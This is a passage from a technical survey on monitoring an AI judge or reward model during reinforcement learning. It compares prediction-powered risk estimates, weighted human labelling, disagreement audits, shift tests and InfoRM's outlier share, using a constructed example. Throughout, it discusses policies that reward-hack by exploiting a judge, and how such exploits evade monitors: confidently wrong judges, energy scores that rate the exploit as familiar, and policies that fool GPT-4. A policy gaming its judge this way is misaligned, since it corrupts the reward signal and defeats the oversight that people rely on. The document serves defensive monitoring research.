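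### Correcting machine labels with a few human ones

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) supplements a small stream of human labels with a larger stream of machine labels. To monitor an AI judge this way, a developer could have a second judge label every sampled answer while people label a random few of them.

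Let ℓ be the first judge's true loss on an answer, measured against the human label. Let ℓ̃ be its *imputed loss*, measured against the machine label instead. With N answers that only the machine has labelled and n that people have labelled too, the estimate of judge error at one step is

R̂ = (η/N) Σ ℓ̃ⱼ + (1/n) Σ (ℓᵢ − η ℓ̃ᵢ).

The first sum runs over the N answers and the second over the n answers. The number η controls how much weight the machine labels get, and setting it to zero leaves the ordinary average of the human-labelled losses.

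Suppose η is 1 and the second judge disagrees with the first on 25% of 5,000 answers. On another 100 answers, people find 30 errors by the first judge, while the second judge disagrees with the first on only 22. The estimated error rate is 0.25 + (0.30 − 0.22) = 0.33. This is higher than the 0.30 from human labels alone because the second judge disagreed less often on the human-labelled sample (22%) than on the other answers (25%), which suggests that the sample was slightly easy.

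Poor machine labels do not bias the estimate. Both groups of answers come from the same policy, so the imputed loss has the same expected value in each. The two terms containing η therefore cancel on average, leaving the expected true loss. For example, if the second judge marked the first as wrong every time, the estimate would be 1.00 + (0.30 − 1.00) = 0.30, which is the average of the human-labelled losses.

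This cancellation requires that people label a random sample of the same policy's answers and that the developer choose η before seeing the current batch. The machine labels can be inaccurate, and their accuracy can change from one step to the next.

### What poor machine labels cost

Machine labels that say little about the true loss leave the estimate noisy. With the best choice of η, the estimate's variance is the variance of the plain average multiplied by

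1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N),

where ρ is the correlation between the true and imputed losses. With 15 machine-labelled answers for each human-labelled one, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of human labels needed for a given precision by about 23%. A correlation of 0.9 reduces it by about 76%.

The best weight η is proportional to the covariance between the two losses, so useless machine labels should get a weight near zero. Zhang, Cai and colleagues estimate the best η from the previous 60 steps. If a developer fixes η at 1, bad machine labels can make the resulting estimate noisier than one based on human labels alone.

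In the constructed example, suppose the second judge gives the right verdict on everything except the rare extra-high-scoring answers, so that its imputed errors are the same ones the error estimator flagged. With plenty of machine-labelled answers, using its verdicts alongside human labels could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to 94% at w = 1, 69% at w = 4, 29% at w = 16 and 6% at w = 64. The savings shrink as the exploit spreads because the second judge misses more of the errors, but the human labels keep the estimate centred on the true error. At w = 16, the betting test from the fourth section would need roughly 800 labels instead of 1,100, while the label-free test would never raise an alarm.

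The method works with a changing policy because its proof allows the distribution of answers to shift at every step, and its confidence sequence, from Howard and colleagues, does not require independent samples. But the test tracks the running risk, so a long period of low risk still delays the alarm.

### The language-model experiment

Zhang, Cai and colleagues monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, as it answered questions from several benchmarks, including tests of general and medical knowledge. From step 200, they used harder questions, which a larger model had answered incorrectly. Each step included one question with a true label and 15 without. The running risk exceeded the tolerance at step 280.

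With true labels alone, the alarm came at around step 530. The table shows the average alarm step for each model that supplied machine labels.

| Source of machine labels | η fixed at 1 | η adjusted during monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

Since each step used one true label, the best combination saved about 80 labels out of 530, or 15%. The delay after the running risk passed the tolerance fell by about a third, from 250 steps to 170. The weakest labeller saved almost no labels until the researchers let η adjust.

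These savings are modest, and the experiments' default false-alarm limit was 25%, much looser than the 5% in the constructed example. The true labels were apparently the benchmarks' answer keys, although the paper describes the task as monitoring with limited human-labelled data. The monitored model answered questions rather than judging another model's answers, and nobody was training a policy against it.

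In an image experiment, the running risk passed the tolerance at step 600. The same approach raised an alarm at around step 760, compared with 800 when using true labels alone. A method that used no labels during monitoring raised no alarm in the period tested.

### Why the judge cannot supply its own machine labels

The monitored judge's own verdicts, which already exist for every answer, are no use as machine labels when the loss counts disagreements. The judge never disagrees with itself, so the imputed loss is always zero, both terms containing η vanish, and the estimate is the plain average of the human-labelled losses.

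Zhang, Cai and colleagues show a self-labelling version that uses a squared loss, which depends on the model's confidence. If a model gives 70% to one label and 30% to the other, and its first choice serves as the machine label, the imputed loss is ½(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.09. If the model is 99% confident, the imputed loss is 0.0001. The imputed loss therefore helps detect a rise in error if the model is less confident when it is wrong. In the image experiment, self-labelling moved the alarm from around step 790 to step 760.

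An AI judge that reports a probability of correctness could use the same loss. However, if that probability is also the reward, training pushes the policy towards answers that the judge confidently accepts. When the policy exploits the judge, the judge is confidently wrong, so its imputed loss falls towards zero on the answers it wrongly accepts.

For accept-or-reject verdicts, a developer therefore needs a second source of labels. Either a judge from another model family or the error estimator from the label-free method would work. The estimator's predicted chance of error can be used directly as the imputed loss. *Who Drifted* similarly uses a cheap judge to reduce calls to a strong one.

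### Checking some answers more often than others

Developers can send suspicious answers for review more often than others if they know each answer's chance of being selected and weight its label by the inverse of that chance.

Suppose that at w = 16 a batch of 1,000 answers contains 200 with the extra-high score. People check half of those and one in eight of the other 800, which gives two samples of 100. All 100 answers in the first sample are wrong, as are 16 in the second.

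- Without weights: (100 + 16) / 200 = 0.58.
- With weights: (100 × 2 + 16 × 8) / 1,000 = 0.33.

The weighted figure matches the true judge error, while the unweighted one nearly doubles it.

For a given labelling budget, the best probability of selecting an answer for human checking is proportional to the standard deviation of its loss, given everything known before labelling. The loss on an answer with error probability e has a standard deviation of √(e(1 − e)), which is 0.5 when e is 50% but only 0.14 when e is 2% or 98%. The answers most likely to be wrong are therefore not necessarily the best ones to check. If the developer already knows that the judge is always wrong about some type of answer, another label on that type adds no information.

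*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) also sends uncertain judge verdicts to people, but to learn which individual verdicts to trust and which to correct. Because the selected verdicts are uncertain ones, the share of mistakes among them would probably overstate the judge's overall error rate.

### Learning which answers to check

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* combines weighted selection with machine predictions. As labels arrive, the method learns to predict both the human label and how uncertain that prediction is. It checks uncertain cases more often but keeps a minimum selection probability for all of them. If f is the prediction, Y the human label and π the probability of a check, each case contributes

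f + (Y − f)/π if a person checks it, and f if not.

The average contribution equals the average human label no matter how bad the predictions are, for much the same reason as in prediction-powered monitoring. The method also learns how to rescale the predictions. It then uses betting to build a confidence sequence, so a developer can stop collecting labels as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

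One experiment measured how often an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agrees with people, using 10,000 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena and predictions from three cheaper models. The true agreement rate was about 62%. The experiment's method needed about 870 human labels on average to reach an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the strongest competing method.

In simulations, most of the saving seemed to come from combining human and machine labels well, with less from choosing which cases to check. When only the selection rule changed, learned selection needed 10.4% fewer labels than uniform selection to reach an interval 6 points wide. When both methods selected cases uniformly, the new method needed 36% fewer labels than a standard prediction-powered betting method to reach an interval 7 points wide.

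Selecting cases on which the AI judges disagreed did much worse than uniform selection. In the simulated data, however, disagreement between judges was only weakly related to how unpredictable the human label was. Disagreement between real judges may be more informative, but a developer should check this before using human labels on those cases.

The published guarantee assumes that all cases come from one fixed population, so it does not cover a policy that changes during training. A developer can still apply the method to a single checkpoint. At the experiment's target of checking one case in five, 870 labels would require about 4,400 sampled answers, or roughly four steps' output in a run that samples 1,024 answers per step. The policy must stay fixed while the answers are sampled, but training can continue while people label them if the developer accepts a result for a slightly older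 policy.

The random selection would still keep each contribution unbiased over many checkpoints, but the developer would need to replace the confidence sequence with one for a changing average or, as in the previous section, bet against a fixed limit on current error.

A changing policy also makes learned selection riskier. Suppose a new exploit accounts for 130 of 1,000 answers and appears among those the method has learned to regard as safe, of which people check only 5%. People will see six or seven examples on average, each with a weight of 20. If the estimate uses weights alone, the exploit answers add a standard error of about 5 points. Checking 20% would reduce that to about 2.3 points. A high minimum probability of checking requires more labels when nothing is wrong, but it keeps the estimate more precise when the policy changes direction.

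### Labelling only where two models disagree

A developer comparing two models can skip many of the labels. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, starts from the fact that two models that give the same prediction on an input are equally right or wrong about it. Any difference in their error rates therefore comes only from the inputs on which they disagree, and a computer can find those without labels.

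When developers update an AI judge, they can run the old and new versions on the same answers from the current policy. If the verdicts differ on 4% of answers, the two error rates can differ by at most 4 percentage points. If a rise of 5 points is tolerable, no labels are needed, provided the remaining margin covers sampling error. If the verdicts differ on 10% of answers, people can label a random sample of the disagreements. When the verdicts are accept or reject, exactly one version is right in each disagreement. If the new version is right in 35% of the sample and the old one in 65%, the estimated rise in error is 0.10 × (0.65 − 0.35), or 3 points.

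Balachandran proves that the number of labels needed with this approach grows roughly as ρ²/ε², where ρ is now the share of inputs on which the models disagree and ε is the tolerance. For a method that does not look for disagreements, it grows roughly as ρ/ε². If the models disagree on 10% of inputs, looking for disagreements therefore reduces the number of labels needed about tenfold.

Balachandran used a tolerance of 1 point in experiments on classifiers, including fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Of 1,672 audits of acceptable updates, 56% finished without any labels. In the 163 audits where the models disagreed on more than 1% of inputs, the median number of labels used was 327, compared with 2,906 when people labelled everything.

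The theory excludes cases where an AI judge's verdict decides how good a model is, such as updates to a chat model. It should still apply when comparing two judges, because their verdicts are then the predictions being tested and people supply the correct labels.

But the method can't detect harm caused by a changing policy. If the judge is frozen, its old and new versions are the same model and never disagree. In the constructed example, the method would certify that nothing had changed, without requesting a label, while judge error rose from 20% to 59%. To measure that rise, a developer must compare the same judge on two sets of answers, which produces no disagreement signal.

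If the judge and the policy change at the same time, the result describes an average over the answers sampled so far. Balachandran tested this with artificial drift. Under sudden bursts, a nominal 95% confidence sequence missed the moving average at some point in about 16% of streams. Restarting every 2,000 inputs and measuring each window's own average reduced the failures to 6.5% of windows.

If a developer adds a second judge and labels only the answers on which it disagrees with the frozen judge, the labels give the difference between the two judges' error rates, not the error rate of either one. At w = 16, a second judge that misses only the rare kind of wrong answer disagrees with the first on 12% of answers, and the first is wrong about all of them. The developer would estimate the first judge's error rate at 12% when it is 33%, because both judges accept the rare wrong answers and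 nobody labels them. Labelling a random 10% of the answers on which the judges agree, and giving each of those labels a weight of 10, would correct the estimate.

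## What are tests for any change still good for?

Every method of reducing the number of human labels needed still requires a developer to decide when to collect labels and which answers to label. A raw shift test can guide both decisions because it can show, without labels, that the policy now writes kinds of answers on which nobody has checked the judge.

### What a shift test can show without labels

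Cobb and Van Looveren point out that labels are usually missing when a model is in use, since nobody would need its predictions otherwise. Most monitors therefore have to look for changes in the inputs.

Shift tests are also fast. In the constructed example, the ideal test raises an alarm in the fourth step, while a risk test needs about 1,000 labels even at w = 16. If a software bug started cutting answers short, a shift test could flag it within a step or two. Reading a few of the new answers is then sometimes enough to identify the problem. In the debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues, where the policy learned to impersonate the judge, anyone who read the unusual answers would have seen what was wrong.

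A shift test can also detect kinds of answers that are missing from the calibration data. The old labels can't be used to estimate the judge's error on these answers, even with reweighting, because none of the labels are for answers of that kind. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that the guarantees for reweighted training typically become vacuous in this situation.

If u is the share of current answers that are unfamiliar in this sense, and e is judge error on the familiar ones, then overall judge error must lie between (1 − u)e and (1 − u)e + u. Suppose the calibration sample in the constructed example happened to miss the rare answers with an extra-high score.

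| | w = 1 | w = 4 | w = 16 | w = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unfamiliar answers | 1% | 5.5% | 20.6% | 51.8% |
| Judge error if the judge is right about all of them | 19% | 16% | 12% | 7% |
| Judge error if the judge is wrong about all of them | 20% | 21% | 33% | 59% |

At w = 4, even the worst case is within the 25% limit, so the developer needs no new labels. At w = 16, the range is 12% to 33%, so the developer needs new labels to tell whether the shift is harmful. The calculation is easy here because the judge's mistakes on familiar answers depend only on the score. With real answers, the developer would need an estimate of e for the new mix of familiar answers and a detector for the unfamiliar ones.

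### Retraining whenever the data change

*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) treats a change in the data as a reason to retrain. Prediction algorithms usually rely on the assumption that their data are independent draws from one distribution (the i.i.d. assumption). The paper proposes monitoring that assumption with conformal test martingales, the betting method described earlier, and retraining when the evidence against it is strong enough. One of its schedules has a planned lifespan of a million observations and at most a 3% chance of retraining early unnecessarily.

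In one test of the alarms, models learned to predict the quality ratings of white wines and then received red wines, on which their predictions were clearly worse. When the test used signed prediction errors, which require the true ratings, the median alarm came after 55 to 156 red wines, depending on the model. It came after only 29 when the test ignored the ratings and measured how far each wine was from its nearest neighbour in the training data.

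The label-free test was the fastest, but it would have raised an alarm even if the model had predicted red wines well. Vovk and colleagues write that if a model is robust to a moderate change in inputs, tests based on its prediction errors will not detect the change. They consider this reasonable because the model does not need retraining. Their position is therefore closer to risk testing than the slogan "retrain when the data change" suggests. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) continues this line of work.

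Retraining at every change makes sense when changes are rare and retraining is cheap. According to Cobb and Van Looveren, many older detectors triggered cheap, automatic retraining, whereas modern models can be difficult and expensive to adapt. Retraining an AI judge also requires new human labels. Suppose a developer in the 100-step run responds to every alarm by collecting 1,000 labels and restarting the shift test from the current policy. If the judge turns out not to need changing, the test alarms again about every five steps, for a total of about 20 alarms and 20,000 labels. About 15 of those alarms come before the shift is harmful.

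### Tests for changes that look harmful

Some tests try to ignore harmless changes without measuring judge error directly. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2021) replaces the null hypothesis of "no change" with "the new sample is not substantively worse than the old one". The user chooses an outlier score, where higher is worse, and the test compares how common high scores are in the two samples. It gives more weight to the worst scores, so differences among ordinary cases have little effect on the result.

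What counts as "worse" depends on the score. In one example, a model sorts iris flowers into species using their measurements. On a random split of the data, a test based on telling old flowers from new ones found a difference, but tests based on prediction errors and on uncertainty did not. On another split, the new sample contained only the most typical flowers. A score for unusualness raised no concern, although these flowers were hard to classify because two species overlap in that range of measurements.

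For an AI judge, the score could be its uncertainty about each answer. But an exploited judge is confidently wrong, so the new sample could look better while the judge gets worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas add that Kamulete's test is designed for a single look at the data, so a developer who ran it after every step would need to correct for repeated testing.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) use a few labels to judge whether a shift is harmful. They train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, then get true labels for the inputs it most confidently classifies as new. If the monitored model does badly on those inputs, they treat the shift as harmful.

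In their experiments on images, this separated harmful shifts from harmless ones with only one label for every 100 to 1,000 images. For example, they trained a model on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. The test detected the change, but the model's accuracy did not drop. They even found a harmless shift in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set.

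Labelling only the most unusual inputs exaggerates how common mistakes are, just as reviewing only the highest-scoring answers does. At w = 4 in the constructed example, the most unusual 5% of answers are all of the rare wrong kind. A developer who labelled only those would measure a judge error of 100% and call the shift harmful, when overall judge error is 21%.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs to a reward model

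LeVine and colleagues tried to detect when their reward model was facing unfamiliar text, using only its scores. For two responses to a prompt with scores r₁ and r₂, they computed an *energy score*:

energy = −log(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

High scores give low energy, which they interpret as a sign that the text resembles the training data.

The energy score was a weak detector of translation. When the responses were translated, it ranked a translated example as less familiar than an original one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When only the prompts were translated, the figure was 63%. Catching 95% of the translated responses also meant flagging 71% of the originals.

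The reward model's own confidence was no more reliable as a warning. LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the responses. When the changes were light, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. Its confidence fell to match its accuracy only when the changes were heavy. A policy in training may mostly produce lightly changed responses, for which the warning is least reliable.

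Reinforcement learning creates a worse problem for this detector. Training raises the reward, and a higher reward means lower energy, so the policy's answers look more familiar as training proceeds. In the constructed example, the energy is −0.7 for a pair of rejected answers, −1.7 for a pair of ordinary accepted answers, and −2.7 for a pair of the rare wrong kind, so the detector would rate that last pair, the exploit, as the most familiar.

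### InfoRM's outlier share

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) examines the reward model's internal representation of a response rather than the score. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a list of numbers and computes the reward from that list. Training encourages the list to keep information about which response people preferred and discard everything else, so changes that don't matter to people should mostly disappear from it.

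They measure how unusual the policy's responses have become in four steps.

1. Compress a set of responses from the initial policy, and compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
2. For each response from the current policy, with representation s, compute the squared *Mahalanobis distance*, d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ). With a single dimension, d is the distance from the mean in standard deviations.
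3. Find the probability that a response from the initial policy would be at least this far away, assuming that the initial representations follow a normal distribution. Call the response an outlier if the probability is below 0.01.
4. Report the share of current responses that are outliers.

If nothing has changed, about 1% of responses should be outliers. Real representations are only roughly normal, and Miao and colleagues filter out extreme initial responses to bring them closer to normal. A developer should therefore measure the starting share of outliers on fresh responses from the initial policy rather than assume 1%.

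The main experiments used four models, Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with prompts testing helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 labelled responses as reward hacking if they showed known faults, such as excessive caution, missing the point or repetition. These responses were consistently outliers, while the policy's other responses stayed close to those of the initial model. In training with a standard reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4's preference for the policy over its initial version also declined late in training.

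Miao and colleagues then subtracted a multiple of the distance from the reward to penalize unusual responses. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy and the percentage in which it preferred the alternative. The rest were ties. All the policies trained with InfoRM, so only the penalty differs.

| Initial model | Against no penalty: helpfulness | Against no penalty: harmlessness | Against a KL penalty: helpfulness | Against a KL penalty: harmlessness |
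|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28–24 | 39–16 | 57–13 | 30–24 |
| Llama3-8B | 26–21 | 44–18 | 62–17 | 32–26 |
| Mistral-7B | 32–19 | 42–20 | 51–16 | 33–27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32–28 | 35–20 | 51–17 | 32–28 |

The distance penalty helped in every comparison, most clearly against a KL penalty on helpfulness. Miao and colleagues also propose using the outlier share to tune training settings and decide when to stop a run early.

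### Does the outlier share measure harm?

The penalty results are the best evidence that distance in the compressed representation measures more than change. Penalising this distance improved the responses, which should not have happened if it were unrelated to quality. This penalty also worked better than the KL penalty, which restrains every change in wording, so the distance seems to track bad changes more closely than KL divergence does.

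But GPT-4 both labelled the hacked responses and compared the policies, so the experiments measure harm by GPT-4's judgments. A policy that learned to fool GPT-4 would have looked healthy. This is a real possibility, since Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies that learned to write refusals a strong model kept rating highly. The list of known bad behaviours also favours the measure, because verbose or overcautious responses differ visibly from the initial policy's.

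The formula uses no human verdicts on current responses. In the constructed example, the starting scores have a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.51. If the compressed representation is just the judge's score, an answer scoring 2 is 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Its probability is 0.006, which makes it an outlier, while answers scoring 0 or 1 are not. The outlier share is then the top row of the table of unfamiliar answers, which rises from 1% to 51.8%. Like KL divergence, this share is the same whether the judge is right or wrong about these answers.

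Stopping the run when the outlier share reaches 5% would end it at step 47. That is a good place to stop if the rare answers are wrong, because accuracy is close to its peak of about 0.72. If they are right, accuracy is 0.77 at step 47 and would have reached 0.86 by step 100.

InfoRM computes its reward from the compressed representation, so even successful training can't raise the average reward without moving the representations. In the published runs, good responses apparently moved too little to become outliers, but they might move further if the policy learned to write much better answers than its initial version did.

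The measure could also miss harm. If InfoRM represents a right and a wrong answer identically, they get the same reward and the same distance. The wrong answers in Wang's experiments looked like ordinary solutions, so they might never have become outliers.

Even in the published runs, the link between outliers and hacking depended on the representation and the distance measure. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in a standard reward model did not reliably indicate hacking. Within InfoRM, Euclidean and cosine distance did not separate hacked responses from normal ones. The outlier share is a raw shift test on a well-chosen summary of each answer, so a developer would need human labels to learn whether a rise in a new run means harm.

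### A two-stage rule

A developer can use a shift score, such as the outlier share, to decide when to buy labels, and a risk test to decide whether to stop.

1. Compute the shift score on all outputs at every step.
2. Have people label a few randomly chosen answers at every step, whatever the score.
3. When the score passes a level fixed in advance, buy a larger batch of labels on the current policy's answers. Choose some from the answers that the score flags and the rest at random.
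4. Run the risk test on the random labels, and stop training only if it alarms.

The labels on flagged answers show what is new and whether the judge handles it. The risk test could also use these labels if they were given inverse-probability weights. Rabanser and colleagues come closest to this rule, but they label only the inputs that look most unusual.

Using the shift score to decide when to buy labels doesn't undermine the false-alarm guarantee. If judge error is within the limit at every step, that includes the steps where the score triggers labeling. Each batch needs its own share of the 5% false-alarm budget, as separate tests at each checkpoint do.

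| Shift score | Risk test | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No alarm | Continue with the few random labels |
| High | No alarm | Continue, buy more labels, and treat judge error as unknown until they narrow the range |
| High | Alarm | Stop, and start the investigation with the flagged answers |
| Low | Alarm | Stop, and check for a change in the judge, a change in the human standard, or an exploit that the score misses |

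A high shift score with no alarm from the risk test is easy to misread. Suppose people label 75 random answers at step 47 and find 16 judge errors, or 21%. The risk test doesn't alarm, but a 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 13% to 32%. Judge error may have fallen, or it may be well above the 25% limit. The developer should report that interval, because readers may take "no alarm" to mean that judge error is below the limit.

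Some developers may not accept training under that uncertainty. They could pause after a large shift and resume only when labels show that judge error is below 25%. If the true error is 21%, they would need about 300 random labels for an even chance of showing this. The pause would also delay runs in which nothing is wrong, so the two-stage rule doesn't include it.

### The rule on a budget of 800 labels

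Suppose a developer can collect 800 labels for the 100-step run and wants an alarm if judge error exceeds a fixed limit of 25%. The rule uses one random label per step, or 100 in total. The other 700 go to three batches, at outlier shares of 5%, 10% and 20%, with a quarter of each batch going to outliers. For simplicity, the steps below ignore sampling noise in the outlier share.

| Outlier share | Step | Labels on outliers | Random labels | True judge error |
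|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47 | 25 | 75 | 21% |
| 10% | 72 | 50 | 150 | 25% |
| 20% | 99 | 100 | 300 | 33% |

At step 47, the developer learns that the judge is wrong about all 25 outliers it accepted. The risk test correctly raises no alarm, because judge error is within the limit. But the developer knows about the flaw 27 steps before the flaw makes the shift harmful, and can repair the judge by giving those answers no reward. If nobody repairs it, the third batch has about a three in four chance of triggering the risk test.

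Alarming on shift alone would have stopped the run at about step 4, with accuracy at 0.61 and no information about the judge.

Labelling eight random answers per step also uses 800 labels. The average judge error over the whole run is only 23%, so a test of the running risk should not raise an alarm. Testing each block of 25 steps separately works better, but the last block has only 200 labels, with an average error of 29%. With the same overall limit on false alarms, the test on that block has about a one in six chance of raising an alarm. By step 47, labelling at this constant rate would have found about ten of the rare answers, mixed in with about 65 other judge errors. Someone reading the errors carefully might notice the pattern, but would have needed 376 labels instead of 147.

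If human labellers had found the outliers right, the developer would have learned from the first 25 labels that the new answers were welcome. Training would then have continued to an accuracy of 0.86. Stopping at the shift alarm would have prevented this.

The advantage disappears if the shift score misses the exploit. The rule then never triggers a batch of labels, and the 100 scattered labels have almost no chance of revealing the harm, so constant labelling does better. Using several different shift scores, or using more of the label budget for random labels at every step, makes such a miss less likely. The more a developer relies on the score to save labels, the more harm can go undetected when the score misses an exploit.
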